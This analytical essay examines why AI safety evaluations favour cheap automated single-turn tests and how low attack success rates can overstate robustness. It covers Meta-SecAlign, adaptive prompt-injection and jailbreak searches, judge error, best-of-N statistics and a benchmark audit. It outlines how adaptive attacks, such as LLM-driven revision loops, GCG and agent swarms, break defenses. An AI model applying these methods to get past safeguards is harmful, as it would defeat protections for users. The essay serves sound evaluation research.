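# Why Safety Evaluations Favor Threats That Are Cheap to Automate, and Whether Robustness Claims Overstate Safety

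## Threat models, attack success rates and what makes a test cheap

A safety evaluation is an organized search for harmful behavior in an AI system. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, much of that search is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail. The result is usually a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). Robustness claims, which are published statements that a model or defense resists attack, usually rest on a low ASR. Developers cite such figures when they release models, and researchers cite them when they propose defenses. In many of the tests behind these figures, a program sends a stored prompt, receives one reply and scores it, with no person involved. Such tests are quick, and anyone can repeat them. Evaluators may choose which threats to measure based on that convenience, and robustness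 claims may overstate safety as a result.

### One defense, two success rates

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained language models to resist prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user. They tested the defense on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in which the model calls software tools on a user's behalf. Planted instructions succeeded in 14.7% of cases against the original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and in 1.9% against the trained version. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked the same defense on AgentDojo and succeeded 96% of the time.

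The attacks behind the 1.9% were static, meaning that the testers reused prewritten text unchanged. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which is designed or revised for the particular defense being tested. A language model proposed variants of the planted text, a program tried each one on the defended model, and the more successful variants became the starting point for the next round. The increase is not always so large. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest ASR, averaged over the defenses on one small model, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The paper tested the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases because the full set would have cost too much.

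Whether the 96% refutes the 1.9% depends on the threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because a robustness claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can insert or change text in untrusted data and knows the user's request and the model's input format, but cannot change the trusted messages. An attack succeeds when the model does what the attacker wanted, even if it also finishes the user's task. The threat model doesn't limit how many drafts the attacker may try, so it includes an attacker who searches for one that works. The current version of their paper reports that one such attack, an adaptive method called GCG that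 uses the model's internal gradients to search for an effective string of characters, succeeds 47.1% of the time against the same trained model on another benchmark. The paper also acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved.

Chen and colleagues assume a well-meaning user and declare jailbreaks out of scope. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse.

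A single-turn test has one prompt and one response, while in a multi-turn test the attacker continues the conversation and can react to earlier responses. AgentDojo's standard attacker plants one text and cannot reply to the agent, so from the attacker's side the test is much closer to single-turn. Papers on agents often call AgentDojo multi-turn because the agent takes many steps. Chen and colleagues say they did not evaluate attacks that spread instructions over several messages.

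Finally, a test needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. If the attack plants an instruction to send an email, a program can check whether the email was sent. For a jailbreak, the judge has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful, and evaluators mostly use another language model for that.

### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, in the same sense in which the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. What it estimates depends on a *probabilistic threat model*, which they define for jailbreaks as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*):

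- *s* is the success criterion, a rule that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response really is the undesirable behavior and 0 if it is not.
- *D* is the distribution of goals, the population of harmful requests that the claim is about.
- *C* is the set of conditions: the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

For a single try, the quantity of interest is α, the probability that a request *P* drawn from *D* gets a response *L*(*P*) with *s* = 1. Evaluators almost never have *s* or *D*, so they substitute a judge *J* for *s* and a finite list of requests for *D*. The ASR is the share of requests on the list for which *J* returns 1. A confidence interval can express the sampling noise from a small list, but not the bias from an unrepresentative list or a bad judge.

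In the Meta-SecAlign case, the setting stayed the same but *C* changed from an attacker with a few stock templates to one who gets feedback and can try many drafts. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so both can be correct.

An ASR in this literature usually measures the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If an attacker tries fifty wordings of one request and one works, most papers record one success out of one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that was decided by how successes were counted. Huang and colleagues had tested their own jailbreak method against GCG on a Llama 2 model and reported 0.89 against 0.31. For the 0.89, a request counted as broken if the best of 392 responses was harmful (49 settings of the model, eight samples each), while the 0.31 was based on one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues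 liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They then sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study, with a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% for a single try.

### One try, ten tries, a hundred

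Suppose a test sends every request once and 1% of the replies are harmful. This score doesn't determine how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If every request has an independent 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*k*, which is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100. If instead 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is still 1% after 100 tries.

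*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between by letting the chance of success vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the result for a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, whose average is again 1%.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance | 1% of requests always succeed | Chance varies (Beta) |
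|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |

The same work distinguishes an attacker who repeats one request from one who draws a fresh request each time. Only the average success rate across requests matters for the second attacker. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer therefore has a 63% chance of getting one within 100 tries, even in the case where 99% of requests never succeed.

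The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports an average success rate of 57% for a single attempt and 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. The second figure would have been close to 100% if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, and it would have stayed at 57% if repeating an attack never changed its outcome. So some of the attacks that failed at first had a real chance of succeeding when repeated, while others had hardly any.

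The formula also assumes that the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of a hundred draws that used one fixed prompt and a target with its randomness turned off, so the draws differed only because of irregularities in how the server grouped its work. An evaluator learns little more from a hundred such tries than from one. The paper proposes counting the distinct responses as a check. Some evaluators want the opposite rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *k* tries succeed, which is sensible when the question is how dependable an attack is. Under that rule, the success rate for the first world in the table drops from 1% to 0.01% after two tries.

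### The one-way inequality

A working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search proves much less because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. Herley (2016) argues more generally in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but can never show that it is secure.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this into mathematics for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. The attacker may replace a picture *x* with any picture *x*′ in a small neighborhood *N*(*x*). The true adversarial risk is the average, over pictures, of the worst loss in the neighborhood:

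*L* = E[ max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of loss(*x*′) ]

Nobody can search the whole neighborhood, so the evaluator picks some attack *f*, which returns one candidate *f*(*x*), and measures

*L̂*(*f*) = E[ loss(*f*(*x*)) ]

Because *f*(*x*) is a member of *N*(*x*), its loss cannot exceed the maximum over *N*(*x*), so *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L* for every attack *f*. Uesato and colleagues call the difference *L* − *L̂*(*f*) the model's *obscurity* to *f*. It measures how much of the model's weakness *f* misses.

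The argument doesn't depend on the inputs being images. If planted texts replace *x*′ and attack success replaces loss, the measured ASR is a lower bound on what the best attacker within the threat model would achieve. Measured robustness, which is 100% minus the ASR, is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness. Both bounds hold only if the judge is right and, because the goals are a sample, only up to sampling error.

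Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary, though, looks for the failure directly instead of sampling at random. A determined search that fails is therefore better evidence than a casual one, and Nasr and colleagues ask evaluators to try as hard as they can to break a defense before reporting that they could not. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search. An automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had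 been independent draws, that result would put this attacker's success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but it would not limit the success rate of a different attacker.

Herley also concludes that if nothing can show a system to be secure, nothing can refute the claim that it is insecure. A critic of robustness claims who always says "a stronger attack would have worked" can therefore never be proved wrong. The inequality gives the direction of a possible error but not its size, which may be zero. To show that a particular claim overstates safety, somebody has to produce the stronger attack.

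### Weak attacks, narrow scope and bad judges

A low ASR can mislead in different ways, which call for different remedies. *Weak-attack error* is the overstatement of robustness that results when a test misses attacks the stated threat model allows, and the remedy is to test with a better attack. For example, treating Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% as a ceiling for every attacker Chen and colleagues describe would be a weak-attack error of about 94 percentage points.

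A *narrow-scope error* is an overstatement that occurs when someone reads a result for one threat model as a result for others. A buyer who took the 1.9% as a sign that the model refuses dangerous requests would make this error, and better prompt injection testing would not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the threat model a defense was built for. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure is worthwhile research but does not break the defense. Which error has occurred therefore depends on the exact claim, and the two are hard to tell apart when the claim is vague.

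Both of these make a system look safer than it is. *Judge error* can move the number either way. Write TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for single tries, the expected ASR is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have a true ASR of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected measured ASR is 0.6 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, while on the second those rates are 76% and 16%. A table of results would therefore rank the second system as safer, although the two are equally safe.

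When the true rate is low, false alarms affect the formula's result more than missed successes do. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report nearly 6%. Such false alarms are a known problem with jailbreak judges. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A judge that missed half of all successes could turn a true 3.8% into a reported 1.9%, but it would have to miss 98% of them to turn 96% into 1.9%. If a rate reported as near zero turns out to be that high, the attack used in the original test is a much more likely cause than the judge.

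### What makes a test cheap

In older research, attacks on image classifiers were cheap to test. Rando and colleagues list what that research could take for granted: a clear goal (make the program mislabel the picture), a bound on the attacker (for example, change each pixel by at most 8/255), a simple metric (accuracy on a test set) and a model that researchers could hold fixed and inspect. Tests of language models have none of these by default. Harmful text has no formal definition, any input may be an attack, and companies update their models without announcing it. An evaluator who wants a cheap test of a language model has to pick or construct a threat that allows one.

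Five properties account for most of a test's low cost. The attacker gets a single turn, so each attack takes one call to the model and nobody has to script a reaction. The prompts come from a fixed list, which one team writes and every other team can reuse. No person takes part, which matters because skilled attackers are expensive and their performance is uneven; the human arm of Nasr and colleagues' study was a competition with more than 500 participants. A program can check the outcome. The target does not change, so a second run gives the same answer as the first.

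*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests a threat that can be scored by a fixed rule. In its 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is a randomly paired tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs while the user is booking a tutor. An attack succeeds only if the tool name and numbers match exactly and the text matches almost exactly, so scoring doesn't require a judgment about harm. A success therefore shows that the model obeyed the wrong party, but doesn't directly show whether anyone would have been harmed. Kurakin and colleagues defend the choice partly by arguing that harmless steps can add up to an attack, because listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine but together amount to ransomware.

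The same study shows that a test can have some of the five properties without the others. Its attacker is a swarm of AI agents that share notes, read the target's responses and revise their texts until one works. No human takes part and the scoring is mechanical, but the designers made the attack as adaptive as they could. A program can also carry on a conversation over many turns, with one language model as the attacker and another as the target.

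Attacks that people develop can also become a fixed test. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks in one of AgentDojo's four environments and tried them on tasks they had held back. The ASR rose to 81%, from 11% for the strongest standard attack. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments. They were designed against one particular model, but anyone could now replay them as a static test.

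Some automated attacks still require many queries. Replaying a stored prompt takes one query, but according to Nasr and colleagues, GCG in its original form takes 256,000 (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

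## Why evaluators would choose cheap tests: cost, credit and selection

### What $10,000 buys

Running a stored prompt costs far less than a person's time. Suppose an automated trial costs $0.05 and a session with a skilled human attacker costs $40. Then $10,000 buys 200,000 automated trials or 250 human sessions. If the success rate is 50%, the standard error (how far chance typically moves an estimate) for *n* independent trials is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or about 0.1 percentage points for the automated test and 3.2 for the human one.

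The standard error leaves out bias, the gap between what a test measures on average and what the evaluator wants to know. Mean squared error accounts for both because it equals bias squared plus variance, which is the square of the standard error. Suppose the evaluator is concerned about people who keep talking to the model, and these attackers succeed 50% of the time while stored prompts succeed 40% of the time.

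| | Automated test | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials for $10,000 | 200,000 | 250 |
| Bias (percentage points) | −10 | 0 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Mean squared error (squared points) | 100 | 10 |

In this example, 25 human sessions costing $1,000 would be as accurate as the whole automated test, and spending more on automated trials would hardly improve its accuracy. The automated test would be the better buy if its assumed bias were below about 3.2 points, or if the evaluator were worried about attackers who replay stored prompts. Human tests can be biased too, because hired testers may be less skilled or persistent than real attackers.

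The automated test may also be less precise than it appears. Suppose the 200,000 trials repeat 200 requests a thousand times each, and that half of all possible requests always succeed while the other half never do. The standard error of the estimated success rate across all possible requests is then about 3.5 percentage points, slightly larger than it would be for 250 human sessions that each used a different request.

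Evaluators rarely know how biased their tests are, but survey researchers sometimes do. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. One survey, which recruited people through Facebook, got about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, though its margin of error was negligible. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

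They could work this out only because official counts existed. No such count exists for how often capable attackers would succeed against a given model, so an evaluator can report a standard error but usually not the bias. If evaluators judge tests by their standard errors, they will tend to choose the automated one.

### Credit for measured work

Cost would matter less if evaluators got credit for measuring the right thing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show what can happen when they don't, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a principal hires an agent who divides effort between tasks. In one case, there are two tasks, and the agent's personal cost depends only on total effort. The principal benefits from both tasks but can measure only effort on the first, and pays a wage of α*x* + β, where *x* is a noisy measurement of that effort.

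Each extra hour on the measured task raises the agent's expected pay by α, and time on the other task adds nothing, so any positive α moves all the effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would make them neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

If the principal gains nothing without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract has α = 0, which means it pays a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Suppose the value of the work is the product of the hours spent on each task. On a fixed wage, the agent willingly works 40 hours and splits them evenly, as asked, so the value is 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus for the measured task, the agent works 50 hours, all on that task, and the value is 50 × 0 = 0. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for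 researchers.

For researchers who propose a defense, the measured task is getting a low ASR on a benchmark that others use, while trying seriously to break the defense goes unmeasured. Reviewers can compare two percentages quickly, but they can't easily see how hard the researchers tried. Developers also need numbers at release that let them compare a new model with the previous one and with competitors' models. A custom attack by a skilled team provides such numbers only if the same team attacks every model equally hard.

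*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) applies a related model to scientists. Other scientists see results but not effort or risk-taking, so they can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher was lazy. Rewards that encourage hard work therefore push scientists toward safe projects that reliably produce results. A fixed benchmark is safe because it always produces a number. An attempt to invent a new attack may produce nothing, and others may be unable to tell that the work was skilled. Someone testing their own defense has another reason not to look for new attacks, since a successful one may prevent them from publishing.

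Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single study, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also exclude very large collaborations, where effort is visible. Their model may therefore fit a small academic group better than a big developer's red team.

The multitask argument is weaker when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier. In the general version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task then does less harm and may do good. This is partly true of safety testing. Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm, for example, combined mechanical scoring with an adaptive attack. A group that builds such scoring for a benchmark has done part of the work for a stronger test, but whether it does the rest depends on whether anyone rewards it.

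To remedy this, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a developer, that might mean one team with targets for benchmark coverage and a separate red team on fixed pay.

These models show how incentives could influence evaluators, but they don't establish how evaluators actually behave. In an example from outside safety, Reiter says in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that many evaluations of coding ability use HumanEval, a simple test, because the more realistic SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. Reiter also describes a cycle in which abilities without benchmarks come to seem unimportant, so nobody funds benchmarks for them. This is an experienced evaluator's impression, offered without data.

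### Searching where the light is

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan made a similar point about behavioral science with an old joke in a 1964 book, which he retold in a commentary, *This Week's Citation Classic* (Kaplan, 1980). A drunkard looks for his door key under a street lamp, though he dropped it elsewhere, because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk abstract from PhilTech Talks, applies the idea to tests that ask a language model what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The speaker argues that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do when it can act.

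Genetics has better data on this problem. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) predicted the number of publications about each human gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64. Fifteen features provided most of the accuracy, and researchers had already suspected that all fifteen affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show certain genetic signs of importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention.

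That is a correlation, and the easy genes may be important in ways those signs don't reflect. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. Some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their promise. Researchers collected data on these genes first. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were then 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. In a laboratory experiment, showing participants the value of one attractive project also reduced breakthroughs, because more participants relied on others' findings instead of exploring.

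A benchmark with published baselines might have the same effect on safety research, since using it is easier than exploring a threat nobody has measured. But attackers, unlike genes, can move to whatever defenders neglect, so studying the wrong things could do more harm in security than in genetics.

### Goodhart's law and the selection of defenses

Once a benchmark is established, people start trying to do well on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides the law into four mechanisms. The examples here apply them to robustness tests:

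- *Regressional*: the measure differs somewhat from the goal, so the best scores owe something to the difference. A defense may happen to suit the attacks on the list.
- *Extremal*: the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. A benchmark may rank ordinary models well but say little about one trained on thousands of variants of its prompts.
- *Causal*: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Blocking the exact wording of a known attack lowers the ASR and leaves the weakness in place.
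- *Adversarial*: somebody games the measure deliberately.

The regressional mechanism doesn't require bad behavior. Suppose many teams each have a defense whose true ASR is 10%. Each team tests its defense on 100 randomly drawn prompts and publishes only if seven or fewer succeed. Every measurement is unbiased, and the average over all teams is 10%. About 21% of teams will publish, and their average reported ASR will be 6.0%. Tuning has a similar effect. If one team tries ten versions, each with a true ASR of 10%, on a fresh set of 100 prompts per version and reports the best result, it will report 5.7% on average.

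A larger test would remove most of this luck. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.3 points, and a defense with a true rate of 10% would almost never score 7%. Cheap tests have the advantage because a study with only 250 human sessions leaves much more room for chance.

Adding more prompts of the same type doesn't help if a defense happens to suit those attacks. Suppose capable attackers' success rate averages 50% across candidate defenses, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The fixed test's result equals that rate plus an independent error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, a defense with a 20% attack success rate on the test has an expected rate of 35% against capable attackers. The test is unbiased across all candidates, but it understates the expected rate by 15 points for defenses that score 20%, and low-scoring defenses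 are the ones people would most like to publish.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this model, in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the harm is mild. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The highest-scoring defenses would then tend to be worse than those scoring slightly lower. To find out which case applies to robustness benchmarks, researchers would have to test many defenses with both the fixed test and a much stronger one.

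*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional mechanism seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example above, a reader who knew the two standard deviations could correct the 20% to 35%. But readers of a paper on a defense usually don't know the standard deviations or how many versions the authors discarded.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The organizers let some companies test several private variants and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two entries. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap could easily be due to chance,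 but a company that published only the better score would have gained four places without improving its model. This shows that selection can happen on a real leaderboard, but not how much it affects safety scores, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer.

### The case for cheap tests

Even evaluators with unlimited money would want cheap, repeatable tests. A developer that changes a model every week can use a fixed set of prompts to check whether a change has weakened a safeguard. Human testers are less suited to this because they learn, get tired and leave. A fixed set also gives every defense the same attacks, so differences in the results don't come from one team having hired better attackers. A program can cover thousands of requests in many subjects and languages, and can spare people from writing and reading large amounts of violent or abusive text. If a test costs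 only a few dollars to repeat, independent researchers can check a wealthy developer's results.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmark culture in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, but they accept much of this. They cite the statistician David Donoho's idea of "frictionless reproducibility", in which shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers build on each other's work with little effort. They also cite Benjamin Recht's reply that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't."

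The scientific argument for narrow tests goes further. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attacker can use an image classifier's gradients to improve an attack, but this works poorly with text, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Defenders therefore lack a reliable way to find strong attacks to train against. Evaluation can also become circular, because a defense that filters replies with a system similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same harmful replies.

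Rando and colleagues recommend studying some formal, well-defined subproblems, following the example of research on small perturbations of images. Resisting tiny changes to pixels was necessary for security, though not sufficient, and it let researchers compare methods. Rando and colleagues point out that even this problem remains open after a decade. If researchers can't make progress on a problem with clear rules, they see little hope for vaguer ones. They also consider the opposing view, that researchers moved to unbounded attacks because those are the real security problem and the earlier ones were toy problems.

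Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They propose testing one type of harm at a time. On a benchmark that combines copyright with dangerous instructions, for example, a model may lose points for reproducing text its developer never trained it to withhold. They also want academics to spend less effort breaking the latest proprietary model and more on open models that others can study. They present this as a complement to broad assessments.

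The blog post *In Defense of the Streetlight* (4gravitons, 2019) answers Kaplan's joke along the same lines. It argues that someone who wants to search a dark park should first build night-vision goggles under the lamp.

### Where the case stops

These arguments support running cheap tests, but only some of them support claims about a deployed system's safety, because passing a fixed test is still weak evidence about other attacks. Similarly, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think that worst-case security has barely improved.

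Even if the absolute ASR is too low, it can still show which system is better if the bias is about the same for every system. Defenders of cheap tests sometimes rely on this argument. The measured difference between two defenses equals the true difference plus the difference between their biases. If one team tuned its defense on the benchmark and the other had never seen it, the biases probably differ.

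The vaccine surveys had the same problem. The Facebook survey's designers intended it mainly for comparisons over time and between places. Bradley and colleagues found that its error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination. The rank correlation between its ordering of the states and the official one was only 0.31 in March, but 0.78 by May. Comparisons from a biased source can be accurate, but someone has to check them against a better source.

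Regression testing is easier to justify because it compares a system with its own earlier version on the same attacks, but it becomes less informative once developers train on those attacks. Broad tests are also limited, since ten thousand requests sent in the same way cover many subjects but only one method of attack. Protecting people from harmful text is a reason to automate testing, but it doesn't justify using weak attacks, because automated attackers can be adaptive.

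Researchers testing image classifiers could check an evaluation by letting the attack change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure shows that something is wrong with the evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over directly to language models, where even unconstrained attacks could fail without considerable manual effort. A low attack success rate in a cheap test may therefore result from a strong defense or a weak search, and the standard check can't show which.

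Lotfi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, arguing that nobody has yet established that better benchmark scores track real progress in safety. Benchmarks worked well for measuring whether machines could do a task, where success was fairly clear, but whether a system is safe depends on criteria that people have to work out and agree on.

### Telling drift from choice

A researcher may use a fixed single-turn test because they can't afford anything else, because reviewers expect it, or because a narrow problem is a sensible place to start. The test looks the same in each case, so telling these reasons apart requires other evidence.

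The wording of a safety claim is one source of evidence about whether evaluators chose a narrow test deliberately. Rando and colleagues ask authors to say whether they are studying a real security vulnerability or advancing scientific understanding. Someone who deliberately chose a tractable subproblem should be able to name it and limit their conclusions to it. A general claim of safety based on a narrow test suggests that the choice was less deliberate, although it could also be careless writing.

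A change in price would be more revealing. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' study, some mouse genes were cheaper to work on for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise, and researchers turned to them. The equivalent in AI safety would be a free tool that happened to make one threat easy to test but not another, equally serious one. If published tests then shifted toward the first threat, cost would be the likely reason, because researchers who had chosen their subproblem on scientific grounds would have less reason to switch.

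The stage at which expensive tests disappear also matters. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that neglected genes often turn up in large experiments, but that researchers drop them when they summarize and write up the results. By then they have already paid for the measurement, which points toward credit or habit as the reason. Similarly, if developers run long human attacks but leave them out of their reports, cost can't fully explain the omission. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* concludes that both social factors and practical difficulty seem to shape attention in genetics, and the causes may well be mixed in safety evaluation too.

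Researchers who took up a narrow problem as a first step can be expected to move to a harder one once defenses start to pass the test. If they instead replace the old list of prompts with another of the same kind, their behavior fits drift better.

However, a concentration on cheap attacks could reflect a sound judgment about the threat, because attackers have budgets too, and an attack that is cheap for an evaluator to automate is often cheap for a criminal. Stoeger and colleagues could compare the attention a gene received with its importance because they had evidence of importance that didn't depend on how often people had studied the gene. For AI systems, the closest equivalent would be a record of the attacks that people actually use and the damage those attacks cause.

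## What published safety benchmarks test and how they score it

Published benchmarks are easier to study than most safety testing because their prompts, scoring rules and papers are usually public. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. Most of these benchmarks test for dangers that their designers listed in advance, use a fixed set of prompts and report the share of answers that pass.

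### An audit of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, using keywords such as "safety", "bias" and "adversarial". Two authors first coded ten benchmarks to agree on definitions. The team then divided up the full set and coded it in batches, with a second author checking each assignment. They found no new practices after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative.

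| What the benchmark does | Number (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed dataset | 186 | 89% |
| Tests predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Documents its blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

The 170 benchmarks include those that send well-known jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a failure researchers already expect, for instance by using a program to alter old jailbreaks. Five test for problems that other fields have documented but safety testers mostly ignore, and two look for behavior nobody predicted.

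The figure of 72 is less certain than the others. The main text says that these benchmarks specify the risks they "uncover", while the appendix describes the same code as recording risks that a benchmark does not cover. The appendix's reading fits better, because Yu and colleagues use the number to argue that benchmarks should document the risks they leave out, and their example is a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes multi-turn manipulation. If that reading is right, two thirds of benchmarks don't state which risks they leave out, which makes narrow-scope errors more likely.

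Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't show how bad a failure is. A mildly insulting reply and a set of usable weapon instructions each count as one failure. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues would also weight failure rates by how often people make each kind of request.

The 143 figure is the closest thing to a count of single-turn tests, but it also leaves out any benchmark that gives the model context or runs repeated trials. The other 67 benchmarks are therefore not all multi-turn. They include HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark that scores one reply to one prompt, and AgentDojo, whose attacker never gets to reply. The fixed-data count doesn't measure static attacks either, since it includes HarmBench, and some of HarmBench's attacks adapt to the model they target. No published audit appears to count static and adaptive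 attacks separately.

Many of the 210 benchmarks have no attacker. For example, a test of whether a model completes sentences with stereotypes doesn't need an adversary who can respond to the model, so its single-turn design is weak evidence of how researchers test robustness. The audit also gives a benchmark that nobody runs the same weight as one that every developer runs, and its counts can't show why designers made these choices.

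### Benchmarks for agents

When an AI agent acts through software tools, a program can often check what it did. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of agent behavior published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 28 use fixed rules to judge whether the agent behaved safely, seven use a language model, four combine the two methods, and one uses rubrics written by people. The paper's text describes language-model judges as the dominant method, which contradicts the counts in its table.

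Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools. Four run real tools inside software containers, one has a language model imitate the tools, and only one uses live systems. With ToolEmu, the benchmark that uses a language model to imitate tools, a test takes about 15 minutes to set up and run, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks, so the faster method overstated the danger.

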